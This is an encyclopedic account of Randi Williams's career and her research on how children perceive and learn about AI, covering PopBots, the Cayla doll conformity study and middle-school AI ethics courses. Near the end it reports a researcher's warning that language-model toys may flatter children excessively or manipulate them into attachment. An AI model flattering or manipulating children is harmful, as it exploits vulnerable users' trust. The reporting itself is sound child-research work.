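# The Career of Randi Williams in AI Education for Children

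## Engineering studies at UMBC and graduate training at MIT

Randi Williams is an American engineer and education researcher who studies how children understand artificial intelligence (AI) and builds robots, software and lessons that teach them how it works. According to her MIT Media Lab biography, *Randi Williams*, she earned a bachelor's degree in computer engineering from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) in 2016, a master's degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2018, and a doctorate in 2024 from the Media Lab, which researches new technology and design. In Roadtrip Nation's *Randi Williams*, she says she then became a program manager at the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against the harms and biases of AI. By April 2025 she was leading research at Day of AI, a nonprofit that gives schools free AI lessons. That month, UMBC's *Randi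 Williams ’16* (2025) announced that she would become an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University in summer 2026.

Williams's undergraduate research was on sensors, robots and wearable devices, and her focus on children came later. By her own account, her curiosity about young children and the technology around them grew during her studies.

### The Meyerhoff program and the choice of UMBC

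Williams comes from Bowie, in Prince George's County, Maryland. She told Roadtrip Nation that she grew up knowing she would be an engineer, because her upbringing encouraged her to pursue what she was good at. But as a child she "had no idea about research or a Ph.D.," she says in *Randi Williams*, a CSEdWeek profile written for schools. She first learned computer science in high school.

Since middle school, Williams had thought of MIT as the school "for people who want to build things," and by the spring of her last year of high school it had admitted her through early action. But her mother had heard about UMBC's Meyerhoff Scholars Program from a *60 Minutes* segment that aired on November 13, 2011, around the time Williams was applying to colleges. Williams applied, and UMBC invited her to a campus event for its top Meyerhoff candidates. The support and camaraderie she found there led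 her to choose UMBC instead.

The program dates from 1988. According to UMBC's *History*, Robert and Jane Meyerhoff funded it to offer African American men financial aid, mentoring, advising and research experience on the way to doctorates in mathematics, science and engineering. The first class of 19 freshmen started in 1989. Women could join from 1990, and in 1996 the program opened to students of any background who were committed to increasing the representation of minorities in science and engineering. Its co-founder, Freeman Hrabowski, was UMBC's president from 1992 to 2022, including when Williams studied there. Rockefeller University's *Freeman A. Hrabowski* describes the program's method as high expectations, intensive faculty support, and a community of students that lasts after they graduate.

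The program has more than 1,400 alumni, according to UMBC's *About the Meyerhoff Scholars Program*. The National Academies slide presentation *The Meyerhoff Scholars Program* lists 450 doctorates in science and engineering fields and more than 70 faculty posts among them. These are large numbers for one scholarship program, but it selects high-achieving applicants who already want a doctorate, so it is unclear from the totals alone how many would have earned one anyway.

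Williams was a Meyerhoff Scholar from 2012 to 2016, a member of the Honors College, and an affiliate of UMBC's Center for Women in Technology. In UMBC (2016), a graduation profile, she recalled arriving as a "shy and nerdy freshman" whose mentors had her speak in public and lead other students. Nine years later she again credited UMBC with her leadership skills and said that her mentors had always encouraged her to speak up. Both accounts appeared on the university's own news pages, which are likely to be favorable, but they agree that she arrived as a good student and the program pushed her to lead.

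### Wearable sensors, a robotic submarine and three internships

From August 2014 until she graduated, Williams worked in the laboratory of Nilanjan Banerjee, a UMBC professor who builds small sensing devices. In her CV, Williams reports prototyping and testing a smart-textile wearable for diagnosing restless leg syndrome, which causes an urge to move the legs. UMBC's *Keynote Speaker 2025* (2025), a biography for a later campus talk, also lists two projects from the same laboratory, Flex Gloves and Inviz.

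Inviz, a fair example of the laboratory's work, let people with paralysis, who may be able to make only small movements, control things in their home by gesture. It used flexible capacitive sensors made of textile, which Singh, Nelson and colleagues describe in *Inviz*. These sensors respond to changes in the electric field around them when a hand or leg comes near, so the wearer need not press anything. A program then recognizes a gesture from the pattern of changes across several sensors. The team put the sensors into bed sheets, pillows, wheelchair pads and clothing, and combined them with miniature radars, as UMBC's *CSEE research group demonstrates smart fabric for gesture recognition* (2015) explains. The Inviz demonstration paper does not list Williams among its five authors, so hers was presumably a student's share of a larger project.

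For her senior capstone design project, she and her teammates worked on underwater vision for a robotic submarine. Charles LaBerge, who taught her in six courses, including the capstone, called her work "noticeably excellent" and recalled that the rest of the team thought she was a great teammate.

In the summer of 2013, after her first year, she did front-end web design (the part of a website that visitors see) at Jawbone, a San Francisco company that made audio devices and wearable technology. In the summer of 2014, she worked in the Human-Robot Interfaces Group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, where she prototyped a voice command and text-to-speech system for teams of quadrotors (drones with four rotors) and a virtual testbed for them. She first went to the Media Lab the next summer, when she worked in the Fluid Interfaces group under Niaja Farve and Pattie Maes on an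 app that automatically recorded and displayed data about a person's activity from mobile devices.

By the time she applied to graduate school, she had built wearable technology and technology that people could talk to. UMBC reported in 2016 that she was particularly interested in human-robot interaction and in wearable technology for people with disabilities, and that she hoped to work on problems in education and healthcare, though she did not yet plan to teach children about AI.

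### hackUMBC

Her first experience organizing something for other learners came out of her summer at Jawbone. She went there as a fellow of CODE2040, a nonprofit that places Black and Latino computer science students in internships at West Coast startups. Perry Ogwuche, a UMBC computer science student two years ahead of her and also a Meyerhoff Scholar, was a CODE2040 fellow that same year and interned at Redbeacon, an online marketplace for home services. Ogwuche later told an audience at Morgan State University that he had been "literally the only black guy in the company," according to Technical.ly's *Meet the UMBC undergrads who organized their school’s first hackathon*.

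During the ten-week fellowship, the two took part in a hackathon, where teams build a working project from scratch in a day or so, and decided to bring the idea home. Williams told Technical.ly that they wanted to bring back the spirit of Silicon Valley, meaning the belief "that anyone can work to solve the problems around us."

The first hackUMBC ran from 7 p.m. on a Friday to 7 p.m. on Saturday in December 2013. It was free and open to students of any skill level, and nearly 100 came, from biology and media studies as well as computing, according to UMBC (2013). The theme was improving campus life. One team built real-time parking-space sensors, others wrote apps for checking class schedules, and BookSwap won first prize. Faculty and staff judged the entries on usefulness, relevance, technical difficulty and polish. The event has continued since its founders were students, and UMBC has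 reported hundreds of participants at the eleventh annual hackUMBC.

Williams then ran hackathons for younger people in Baltimore about community safety and interactions with the police. These were closer to her later work than anything she did in a laboratory at UMBC, because she asked participants to treat technology as something they could make to address a problem of their own.

### The Personal Robots group

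After graduating summa cum laude, Williams spent the summer of 2016 at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where she made a computer vision system more accurate and easier to use. In September she joined the Media Lab's Personal Robots group, where she stayed until she earned her doctorate. Cynthia Breazeal, who founded and directs the group, advised her for both graduate degrees. According to the World Economic Forum's *Cynthia Breazeal*, Breazeal earned a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science at MIT in 2000, wrote the book *Designing Sociable Robots*, and founded the company behind the home robot Jibo. She also directs RAISE, MIT's initiative on Responsible AI for Social Empowerment and Education.

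The group studies social robots, which are designed to interact with people through speech, expression and gesture. One of them, a small fluffy robot called Mox, told a class of 17 children at a Boston preschool in 2013 its name and how happy it was to meet them. MIT Media Lab's *Robots for kids* describes how a researcher with a laptop and a microphone spoke for Mox from a kitchenette across the hall, while software raised the pitch of her voice. Mox understood nothing the children said, but they still had a conversation with it, which raised the separate question of how they perceived such a partner. Williams has written, in MIT Media Lab's *PopBots*, that she has investigated children's relationship with AI devices since the start of her graduate career.

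She also adopted constructionism, a theory of learning named and developed by Seymour Papert, one of the Media Lab's founding faculty members. Papert held that people learn best by building things that matter to them. This differs from simply making lessons hands-on because the learner has to care about the thing and design it. Under this approach, a four-year-old would learn what a program is by programming a robot with a phone for its head and LEGO bricks for its body, watching what it did and changing it. This is roughly the idea of PopBots, the preschool kit that Williams built for her master's thesis.

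In this way, she wanted children to gain AI literacy, which meant knowing enough about how AI systems work and affect people to use, question and help shape them. In a talk at UMBC in April 2025, Williams separated this from skill with AI tools, which people often take AI literacy to mean. In her slides (Williams, 2025, in *Day of AI*), she first asks for a show of hands from everyone who has used a generative AI tool, meaning one that produces text or images on request, and then from everyone who understands how such tools work.

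The audience next did the tool's job by hand, continuing a sentence about a student's research project one word at a time until the slides showed it describing an art installation about the migration of squirrels. Another slide showed made-up probabilities for the words that might follow "Once upon a," with "time" at 89 percent and "pizza" at 0.005 percent. This is a simplification, because developers train chat systems in further ways once they have learned to predict text. Even so, the game can change how a person treats an answer, because it shows that a fluent sentence made of likely words can be false.

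Understanding the mechanism is only part of the definition. To illustrate the rest, Williams showed a project by a seventh-grade girl who spoke English and Twi, a language of Ghana. The girl turned a Jibo robot into a translator for a patient who could not speak English with her doctor. In what seems to be the same case, Williams told UMBC that the pupil had wanted to be a doctor, had shown no great interest in AI at first, and had often translated for her mother at medical appointments. The girl wrote down whom the robot would help, and then the risks that human translators might lose their jobs and that Jibo might not speak the patient's language. A pupil who had merely typed a sentence into a translation app would have used AI just as successfully, but would have had no reason to think about either risk.

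### Two degrees and five fellowships

Williams arrived at MIT with two fellowships, both awarded in 2016. One came from the National GEM Consortium, which supports graduate students in science and engineering, and the other was the Ida Green Fellowship, which MIT gives to outstanding women. In 2018 she received a Graduate Research Fellowship from the U.S. National Science Foundation. According to her CV, about 2,000 of 10,000 applicants received one that year.

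She completed her master's degree in the spring of 2018 with the thesis *PopBots: Leveraging Social Robots to Aid Preschool Children's Artificial Intelligence Education*, which MIT's catalog dates June 2018. Besides Breazeal, the committee members were Marina Bers of Tufts University, who designs programming tools for young children, and Paul Harris of Harvard, a psychologist who studies how children decide whom to believe.

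The same summer, she taught a Spanish-language workshop on AI and robotics for children in kindergarten to second grade in San José, Costa Rica, and an introductory computing course for high school girls in Puebla, Mexico. In the springs of 2019 and 2020, she was a teaching assistant and helped plan the content for an MIT course on AI education for schools, which Breazeal taught with the computer scientist Hal Abelson.

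Two more fellowships paid for Williams's doctoral years. The LEGO Papert Fellowship, which the LEGO Foundation endowed in Papert's memory, goes to three Media Lab students a year who work on creativity, play and learning. Williams won it in 2019, in the first year of her doctorate. According to Weinstock's *Announcing the 2019 LEGO Papert Fellows*, she was then working with educators on engineering and AI lessons that fit pupils' own cultures. In 2021 she won the two-year Microsoft Research PhD Fellowship. She was one of ten recipients, according to Chen's *Randi Williams named as 2021 Microsoft Research PhD Fellow*, and there were 500 applications, according to her CV. That summer she also interned at Microsoft Research, where she built a platform for training machine learning models (programs that find patterns in examples) and running them on microcontrollers (the small, cheap chips inside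 everyday devices).

Williams's doctorate took longer than she had planned. In an older CV she expected to finish in May 2023, and in a later one, in December 2023. MIT's record of her thesis, *Impact.AI: Democratizing AI through K-12 Artificial Intelligence Education* (Williams, 2024), dates it to February 2024. K-12 means American schooling from kindergarten to the last year of high school. Both of her MIT degrees are in Media Arts and Sciences, the Media Lab's graduate program, although the magazine Black Engineer incorrectly reported that her doctorate was in computer science.

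Breazeal again led the committee. MIT Media Lab's *Randi Williams Dissertation Defense* lists the other three members as Abelson, Tia C. Madkins of the department of curriculum and teaching at the University of Texas at Austin, and Jean Ryoo, director of research at the Computer Science Equity Project of the University of California, Los Angeles. Between 2018 and 2024, the expertise of Williams's outside examiners had shifted from how small children think and program to classrooms and who gets to learn computing in them, and her own research had moved the same way.

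## Children's trust in talking machines and the PopBots lessons

Williams began her research on children by asking what they think a talking device is and when they believe what it says. A child may find a device friendly, think it is clever, or do what it says. These reactions do not always go together, so a child can adore a doll but refuse to take its advice.

In 2017 and 2018, Williams worked on four studies of how children react to talking machines, and she led the one on whether children go along with a talking doll. According to the MIT Media Lab's list of her publications, she was second author on two papers led by Stefania Druga and third author on one led by Jacqueline Kory Westlund. All four papers appeared at the Interaction Design and Children conference.

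### Friendly devices and clever ones

Druga belonged to the Media Lab's Lifelong Kindergarten group, which Mitchel Resnick heads. She and Williams let children play with conversational agents, which are software or devices that answer in spoken or written language. *Hey Google is it OK if I eat you?* (Druga, Breazeal and colleagues, 2017) describes a study of 26 children aged 3 to 10, four of whom did not finish. The devices were Amazon's Alexa, Google Home, the chatbot Julie, and Cozmo, a small toy robot that has wheels and expressive eyes but cannot hold a conversation. Each child played with one device for 15 minutes and then with another. After each turn, the child played a game with ten questions. Two monsters stated their beliefs about the device, and the child put a sticker closer to the monster they agreed with.

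Most of the children called the devices friendly and truthful, but they disagreed about intelligence. Every child aged 6 to 10 who rated Alexa said it was smarter than they were, while 43 percent said so of Google Home and 20 percent of Cozmo. Among the 3- and 4-year-olds, only 20 percent thought Alexa was smarter. Each group had about four or five children, so 20 percent probably means one child, and the percentages show little except that answers varied.

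The children's reasons are more informative. Violet, who was seven and knew a lot about sloths, asked both speakers about them and decided that Google Home was a little smarter because it had answered and Alexa had not. Mia, who was nine, liked Julie better because it had misunderstood her. It misread one of her messages and replied that it did not speak Chinese, and Mia laughed and said she might have had the same exchange with "a normal human."

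In Druga and Williams, *Kids, AI devices, and intelligent toys*, Williams recalls expecting Cozmo to be everyone's favorite because of its technical abilities, but many of the younger children did not notice them. She was also surprised that the children preferred Alexa's energetic voice to Google Home's, which had seemed more human to her.

In *How smart are the smart toys?* (2018), Druga, Williams and colleagues then looked at what children count as intelligence. They recruited 30 children aged 4 to 10 and 23 of their parents. Each participant watched three videos of a mouse in a maze and three of the robot Cozmo in a maze. In each set, the mouse or robot searched systematically in one video, wandered at random in another, and went straight to the cheese in the third. Participants also steered a Cozmo through a LEGO maze using only the view from its camera.

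Most children and most parents thought the robot was smarter than the mouse, although the researchers had designed the videos to make the two equal. Participants rated the mouse that went straight to the cheese highest among the mice, but they rated the robot that did the same thing lowest among the robots because they suspected that someone had told it the answer. They also disagreed about what programming implied. A nine-year-old chose the mouse as smarter because humans had programmed the robot, while an eight-year-old thought the robot got through more easily because of its programming.

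Children aged 8 to 10 gave ratings closer to their own parents' than younger children did, and Druga and colleagues inferred that parents heavily influence children's views by age eight. This is plausible, but the older group had only ten children. The researchers also did not compare those ten specifically with unrelated adults, so older children may rate machines more like adults in general.

### Going along with a doll

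*My Doll Says It's OK* (Williams, Breazeal and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a smart toy, one that uses software to sense, talk or respond, could change what children do. The study used My Friend Cayla, a doll that looks and sounds like a toddler. A researcher used a phone to secretly control what Cayla said.

Forty children aged 4 to 10 first answered five questions on a tablet about whether an act was "OK or not OK." Two were about moral wrongs, teasing and hitting another child, and three were about social conventions, such as standing up during story time. Next, 12 children played tic-tac-toe with Cayla, 14 played with an adult, and 14 had no partner. All the children then answered the questions again. This time, those with a partner heard the partner say that each act was OK before they chose.

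The researchers counted how often children switched from "not OK" to "OK." Compared with children who had no partner, children with the adult switched more on social conventions, but not reliably more on moral questions. Children with Cayla switched more on moral questions (p = 0.033), but not reliably more on conventions (p = 0.142). The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the partner had no effect.

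Williams and colleagues concluded that the doll could directly influence children's moral judgments. This is the study's most striking result, but it is fragile because it comes from 12 children and two questions. The researchers reported six such comparisons, and after a standard correction for that many, only the adult's overall effect would remain statistically significant. Some children may also have been testing the doll. One of them, Jamie, stared at Cayla and rejected its first opinion, then looked again and accepted the next three. Jamie might have been persuaded, or just curious about what would happen.

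Thirty-one of the children took a harder test. A researcher gave each child a box with a treat, asked the child not to look inside, and left the room for up to five minutes. Once a minute, Cayla or the adult encouraged the child to look, and the last prompt was a direct instruction. Eight children opened the box, six of them with the adult. Children with Cayla waited 4 minutes 58 seconds on average, about as long as those with no partner and more than a minute longer than those with the adult. Some scolded the doll. A boy named Casey moved the box away and said Cayla was "being very naughty."

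The researchers found no correlation between children's conformity to Cayla's answers and how intelligent, truthful or lifelike they thought the doll was. At most 11 children answered the survey, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest correlation. But Avery never changed an answer to match the doll's and often told it that it was wrong, then said afterward that Cayla always told the truth, because "She is a very nice doll." Avery's answers are a good reason to watch what children do as well as asking them, as Williams and colleagues recommended.

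In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) similarly reported that children aged 7 to 9 conformed to a group of robots. So it seems likely that children sometimes follow a machine's lead, though Williams's study is weak evidence that they do so on moral questions.

### Two months with Tega

The children in these three studies had only just met the devices. In *Measuring Young Children's Long-Term Relationships with Social Robots* (2018), Kory Westlund, Park and colleagues followed 44 children aged 4 to 7 at three Boston-area schools through seven sessions over two months. Each child met alone with Tega, a soft red and blue robot that the Personal Robots group uses in its research on learning. Tega ran without a hidden operator. It told stories and asked the child to retell them, used the child's name, and sometimes mentioned stories they had told together.

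To measure closeness, the researchers showed children seven pairs of circles that overlapped more and more, and asked which pair was most like their relationship with Tega and with others in their lives. The average ratings, from 1 for the least overlap to 7 for the most, were:

| Relationship with | After the first session | After the last session |
|---|---|---|
| Tega | 4.55 | 5.10 |
| Best friend | 4.82 | 5.03 |
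| Parent | 4.84 | 5.24 |
| Pet or favorite toy | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| A disliked movie villain | 1.81 | 1.77 |

By the end, children rated Tega about as close as a best friend. The increase for Tega was not statistically significant, and the ratings for friends, parents and pets went up too. Kory Westlund and colleagues suggest that the children may have understood the circles better the second time. The children also told Tega more about themselves, averaging 1.57 pieces of information near the end, up from 1.11 near the start.

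But the children became less sure that Tega really liked them. On a scale from 0 to 2, their average answer fell from 1.76 to 1.37. So they did not need to believe the robot liked them to feel close to it. The study mainly tested the measures, and it had no comparison group that spent the two months without a robot.

### How PopBots works

After the first study, Druga and Williams expected that children would judge a device's intelligence differently once they learned how it worked and how to program it. PopBots let Williams test this with children who could not yet read. The robot has a phone for its face and voice, and a LEGO body with motors and sensors. Children control it from a tablet with block-based programming, snapping together blocks that have pictures instead of words to write a program.

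Williams and three colleagues designed three activities for the kit. One is about rule-based systems, which store knowledge as rules and act on it. In this activity, the child teaches the robot to play rock-paper-scissors:

1. The child taps pictures on the tablet to fill in three rules, such as "paper beats rock," and the robot reads them aloud. The child can also teach it wrong rules.
2. The child programs how the robot reacts to a win, a loss or a draw, for instance by spinning.
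3. The game starts, and the child enters each move with a button. The robot looks at the child's last three moves and estimates the probability of each possible next one.
4. If one move has a probability above one in three, the robot announces it as its prediction and plays whatever beats it under the child's rules. Otherwise, it says that it will just guess.

The robot estimates the child's next move with a transition matrix, a table of how likely each move is after a given run of moves. Suppose Sally has played paper five times in a row. Twice she has followed three papers with another paper, and never with anything else. A table built from those counts would predict paper, so the robot plays scissors. If Sally had taught it the opposite rules, it would still predict paper, but it would play rock. The robot learns her habits from her moves, without her typing them in. Ivy, a six-year-old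 who tried the game in a pilot, noticed that she won a lot at first and then began to lose. She explained that "The robot got smarter the more we played."

Another activity teaches supervised machine learning, in which people label the examples first. The child marks foods as healthy or unhealthy by dragging their pictures to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down box. The robot has data on the color, food group, calories and sugar of 20 foods. It compares a new food with the three most similar labeled ones, or with only the most similar one if the child has labeled three or fewer, and puts the new food in the matching group. If a child has labeled only strawberries and tomatoes, both as healthy, the robot classifies chocolate as healthy too.

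Children then discuss how to confuse the robot, for instance by swapping the labels. According to Williams, even very young children understand that an AI depends on what people tell it, and that if it makes many mistakes, it was probably taught badly. That is a useful first idea, but a robot that has only four facts about each food could make mistakes even if every label were correct.

In the music activity, the child chooses how fast a happy, sad, scared or excited song should go and whether its notes should rise or fall, then plays a tune on the tablet's piano. The robot plays back a remix that changes the middle and keeps the rest, so A B A B might become A B E C E A B. Williams called this generative AI, a term that now usually refers to large models trained on huge amounts of data. The robot uses only simple rules and a small table of probabilities.

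### What 80 children learned

In the spring of 2018, the researchers taught the activities to 80 children aged 4 to 6, in five classrooms at four schools in Greater Boston. Each activity took 10 to 15 minutes. Immediately afterward, the children answered multiple-choice questions about it, ten in all. Half of the children scored 70 percent or more, according to Williams and Park (2019) in *A is for Artificial Intelligence*.

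Many questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would produce a fairly high score. The table compares the average scores from Williams's conference slides with the average score a child would get by guessing, calculated from the answer choices in *PopBots Appendix* (2019).

| Activity | Questions | Average score | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 4 | 71.8% | 42% |
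| Food sorting | 3 | 71.5% | 44% |
| Music | 3 | 51.5% | 50% |
| All | 10 | 66.8% | 45% |

The children did much better than guessing on the games and foods, but no better than guessing on the music. One question pulled the music average down. In four of the five classrooms, at most 20 percent of children knew that the remix keeps some of the original notes. About half would have been right by guessing, so most children seem to have actually believed that the robot played a completely different song.

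Scores rose with age, from 59.3 percent at four to 66.6 percent at five and 70.2 percent at six, but the differences were not statistically significant, and there were only ten four-year-olds. Kindergartners did score significantly higher than pre-kindergartners, averaging 70.9 percent against 58.7 percent. When asked which food the robot would think was most like a tomato, 98 percent of kindergartners chose a strawberry over a banana or milk, compared with 39 percent of pre-kindergartners.

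It is hard to tell how much of this the children learned from PopBots. A child who knows fruit could answer the tomato question without seeing the robot, and a child who already plays rock-paper-scissors knows that paper beats rock. Before the lessons, the researchers tested the children's views of robots and their theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes. They did not test them on the AI questions beforehand, and they had no comparison group that missed the lessons or had different ones.

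The best evidence of understanding comes from questions where common sense gives the wrong answer. To say that the robot will call chocolate healthy, a child has to set aside what they know about chocolate. This is much like one of the theory-of-mind tests, in which a child sees a toy pig inside a Band-Aid box and has to say what a boy who has not looked inside would expect to find. Williams reported in her thesis that theory-of-mind skills sometimes affected what children understood.

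Results on these questions varied widely between classrooms. All the children in one pre-kindergarten class got the chocolate question right, and none did in a mixed class of pre-kindergartners and kindergartners. In four classrooms, between 56 and 85 percent of the children correctly answered who would win under reversed rules, but none of the six children in the fifth did. Williams linked such differences to how the children used the kit. For example, those who spent less time training the robot were less likely to get the reversed-rules question right. Kit use may be the reason, but the classes also differed in age and schedule, with two fitting the activities into two days while the others had five.

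The researchers tested the children within minutes of each activity and did not test them again weeks later. Williams has written that children aged 4 to 6 are "completely equipped" to learn about AI algorithms from systems like PopBots. The evaluation supports the weaker claim that, just after playing with a simple program, many of them can predict what it will do.

The lessons also strengthened the children's belief that robots can learn and weakened their belief that robots always follow rules. The children who learned the most were more likely to see robots as smart and more like a person. Williams deliberately gave the algorithm a face and a voice so that children could reason about it socially, and this may have encouraged them to anthropomorphize it (treat it as if it had a mind, feelings or intentions) even as they learned how it worked.

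### Newer AI toys

These results come from devices made before toymakers started using large language models, the technology behind current chatbots. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) watched eight children aged 6 to 11 play with newer toys in small groups at the University of Washington, over two sessions in October 2025. The toys, Gabbo, Grem and Grok, are plush characters made by Curio that can talk about almost anything. The children also completed comics about what might happen next.

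As in 2017, the children began by getting to know the devices as if they were people, asking for their names, birthdays and favorite colors. A girl named Ivy hugged a toy when it said its favorite number was seven. The children also tested how clever the toys were, mostly with arithmetic. Joon cheered when a toy could not follow a question about "5.2 sixtillion," and Logan found it "weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12."

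Williams had tested whether children would obey a doll, but these children had trouble controlling their toys. The toys stopped talking only at the words "go to sleep." When a boy named Elias told one to go to bed, it kept talking, and he complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times." The toys also lost track of requests and started the conversation over, and they sent children to a phone app for music. Children in the 2017 study had the same problem with Alexa and Google Home, which often did not understand what they wanted, and the toys' far better language technology had not solved it.

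Some children then insulted the toys, calling them ugly or evil, and joked about throwing one in the ocean. The toys stayed friendly and often apologized. Dangol and colleagues argue that this lack of consequences encouraged the children to go further. They may be right, but they didn't compare these toys with one that objected to insults. Children had also scolded Cayla, though more like an older child correcting a younger one. But those children were alone with the doll, while the children at Washington had friends to amuse.

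In UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026), Dangol warned parents that such toys could give wrong answers, flatter children excessively, or "manipulate the kids into attachment." Two sessions are too few to show whether a child becomes attached to a toy, and these eight children belonged to a design group that regularly works with researchers. The researchers also did not test whether a child would change a moral judgment because one of these toys disagreed, as Williams had done with Cayla.

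## Teaching AI and its ethics together in middle school

PopBots taught young children that a robot makes mistakes if people teach it badly. For her doctorate, Williams worked with middle school students, aged about 11 to 14, and had them ask whom such mistakes hurt. Children's trust in machines was still part of her motivation. In *Constructionism, Ethics, and Creativity*, a summary of her doctoral research, Williams (2022) wrote that children often form friendly, trusting relationships with smart toys and virtual assistants, "which could make them vulnerable," while most people do not know how AI works.

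Williams's approach was embedded ethics, which means teaching technical and ethical ideas together. Colleges have often put ethics in a separate course or left it to the end. With this method, pupils train a model to recognize pictures and then immediately discuss which people such models work poorly for.

At MIT, Blakeley Payne had already written an AI and ethics course for middle schools, in which pupils built a biased program for telling cats from dogs. Williams adapted many of Payne's activities and added robots and programming, so that pupils could build their own AI projects as well as criticize other people's.

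### A classifier for dog food

The main result was How to Train Your Robot, a five-day course. Williams (2021) wrote in *How to Train Your Robot* that most AI teaching took place in clubs or at schools already strong in science, and she wanted a course that schools with little money could use. Pupils program a $40 robot in a version of Scratch, a block-based programming language, with extra blocks for AI. They need no programming experience, and many activities don't involve programming.

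| Session | Technical work | Ethical work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decide what counts as AI; program the robot | Reason through ethical dilemmas |
| 2 | Train programs to recognize images | Discuss real cases of biased algorithms |
| 3 | Train programs to sort text | Redesign Alexa for schools; look for bias in language data |
| 4 and 5 | Build a project and present it to family and friends | Work out whom the project could help or harm |

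In the summer of 2020, one pupil made a program to tell people whether a food was safe for dogs. The class had learned about k-nearest neighbors, the method PopBots used to sort foods by their most similar labeled examples. The pupil entered 27 examples of safe foods and 14 of unsafe ones. Because there were nearly twice as many safe examples, the program tended to call foods safe. It would have approved raisins, which are poisonous to dogs, if the closest examples were safe fruits.

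Pupils planned their projects with an ethical matrix, a table that lists the stakeholders, or those a system affects, and what each of them cares about. For the dog-food program, the stakeholders might include owners, vets and the dogs. Calling a safe food unsafe deprives a dog of a treat, but calling a poisonous food safe could kill it. A pupil who thinks about the dog therefore knows to fix the second error first, starting by adding more examples of unsafe foods.

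The researchers graded the two subjects more separately than they taught them. They took points off this project's model for its unbalanced data, but graded ethics on whether pupils had named stakeholders, described risks and planned a way for users to give feedback. A pupil could therefore do well on ethics without noticing that their own program made the more dangerous kind of mistake.

### What teachers thought

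Williams first tried the course in ordinary classrooms, over five full school days. For *Teacher Perspectives on How To Train Your Robot*, Williams, Kaputsos and Breazeal (2021) interviewed three of the seven teachers who ran it. The team's hand-built robots caused the most trouble, and one teacher thought the pupils got more into the robots and programming "than diving deep with the AI." Another said that the ethical dilemmas confused pupils, and that the conversation about algorithmic bias was uncomfortable but the children understood it.

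The team replaced the robots with ready-made ones and rebuilt the software. Pupils now trained image models with Google's Teachable Machine, which runs in a web browser, so their pictures stayed on their own computers. Because of the pandemic, the course moved online and shrank to five sessions of two and a half hours. Seven more teachers taught it alongside two researchers.

Each day, the researchers asked these teachers which activities had engaged pupils most, and the teachers repeatedly named programming. They mentioned ethics less often but valued it highly as a chance for pupils to reflect. One praised "the perfect mix" of code and ethics. This is a practical reason for teaching the two together, since a separate ethics lesson would have to hold pupils' attention without the programming they liked.

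Williams and her coauthors concluded that, with training, even teachers new to computer science felt prepared, but the evidence for this is thin. All seven teachers in the online round already taught computer science or a related subject, and they worked alongside researchers. In the classroom round, the teachers who were newer to the topic were somewhat nervous.

The teachers' later use of the course is more convincing evidence, because they would not give up class time for something they thought useless. That fall, six reported using some of the activities with their own pupils, and Williams later said the course had reached about 50 teachers and hundreds of pupils over four years. But teachers wanted more than a week for it, especially for pupils who had never used Scratch, and some planned to drop the robots because even $40 each was too much.

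### What pupils learned in three workshops

*AI + Ethics Curricula for Middle School Youth* (Williams, Ali and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of pupils in three courses, How to Train Your Robot, Creative AI and Dancing with AI. In Creative AI, pupils made stories and pictures with generative tools. In Dancing with AI, they programmed software that responds to movement. Safinah Ali and Daniella DiPaola had each led a paper on activities from Creative AI, and Brian Jordan had led one on the software for Dancing with AI.

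All three week-long courses ran online in the summer of 2020. Eleven teachers helped teach them, and the 78 pupils were about 12 years old on average and came from eight states. Six of the ten schools were Title 1 schools, where at least 40 percent of pupils come from households below the poverty threshold. The researchers gave pupils a questionnaire at the start, set them tasks during the week and scored many of their final projects. Each course had its own tasks, so the results do not show which course taught the most.

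About 90 percent of pupils had heard of AI when they arrived, but many did not know its limits. More than half thought that wireless printers used it, and only 17 percent thought they were smarter than AI.

During the week, the pupils found it easier to recognize bias than to predict what a biased program would do. In Dancing with AI, all 18 pupils who answered worked out that a program that rejected green and yellow apples had been trained only on red ones. Seventeen of 18 worked out that a program that labeled men as doctors and women as nurses had probably been trained on few examples of female doctors or male nurses. Six called that program sexist, and two explained that such hidden bias could lead to unfair treatment.

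Another question described a worker who preferred green M&Ms and had trained a program by labeling candies "yummy" or "not yummy." All 14 pupils expected the labels to favor green. But when the factory added a pink candy, only nine correctly guessed that the program would call it "not yummy." Two thought it would be "yummy" because it looked like an M&M, and three thought the program would not have enough information to decide. A program like this assigns one of its labels even to something it has never seen. When it sorts people, those missing from its training data still get a label, which may well be wrong.

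Creative AI taught pupils about generative adversarial networks, or GANs, then one of the most common ways to generate media. A GAN has two parts. The generator makes an image, and the discriminator judges whether it looks like the real images it has learned from. If the discriminator rejects the image, the generator uses that feedback to make another. Before the lessons, 7 of 17 pupils knew what happens after a rejection, and afterward 12 did. But only 4 of 11 pupils knew by the end that the two parts compete, up from 2. The course may have misled some pupils by comparing the parts to an art student and a teacher, who normally work together.

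Pupils also practiced spotting deepfakes, which are fake images and videos of people made by AI. Their average score was 53.4 before they learned any techniques and 53.6 after. Many said afterward that it was hard to tell real from fake. That lesson will probably last longer than tips about visual flaws, because developers keep removing those flaws.

In How to Train Your Robot, pupils listed features that a neural network, a program that learns to recognize patterns from examples, might use to tell playing-card suits apart. They named 4.7 features on average, of which 2.8 were correct. Some thought the network would count a shape's sides, and the instructors had never told them it could not.

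Pupils' thinking about stakeholders was narrower than the course intended. One question asked whom Amazon should consult before selling a smart toaster, and what those people might care about. Of the ten pupils who completed it, eight named customers, eight named the company, and three named manufacturers, shippers or investors. All ten mentioned money. Their answers left out people the toaster might affect who neither buy it nor profit from it. One pupil designed a project to feed homeless people but struggled to imagine their concerns. Williams and colleagues suggested giving pupils more time and more chances to talk to the people they design for.

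The final projects were better. In How to Train Your Robot, all 20 pupils graded on identifying stakeholders named enough suitable ones, and 12 of 16 described the risks well. But in Dancing with AI, only eight of 21 pupils handed in a complete ethical matrix, and several copied values from the example they were given.

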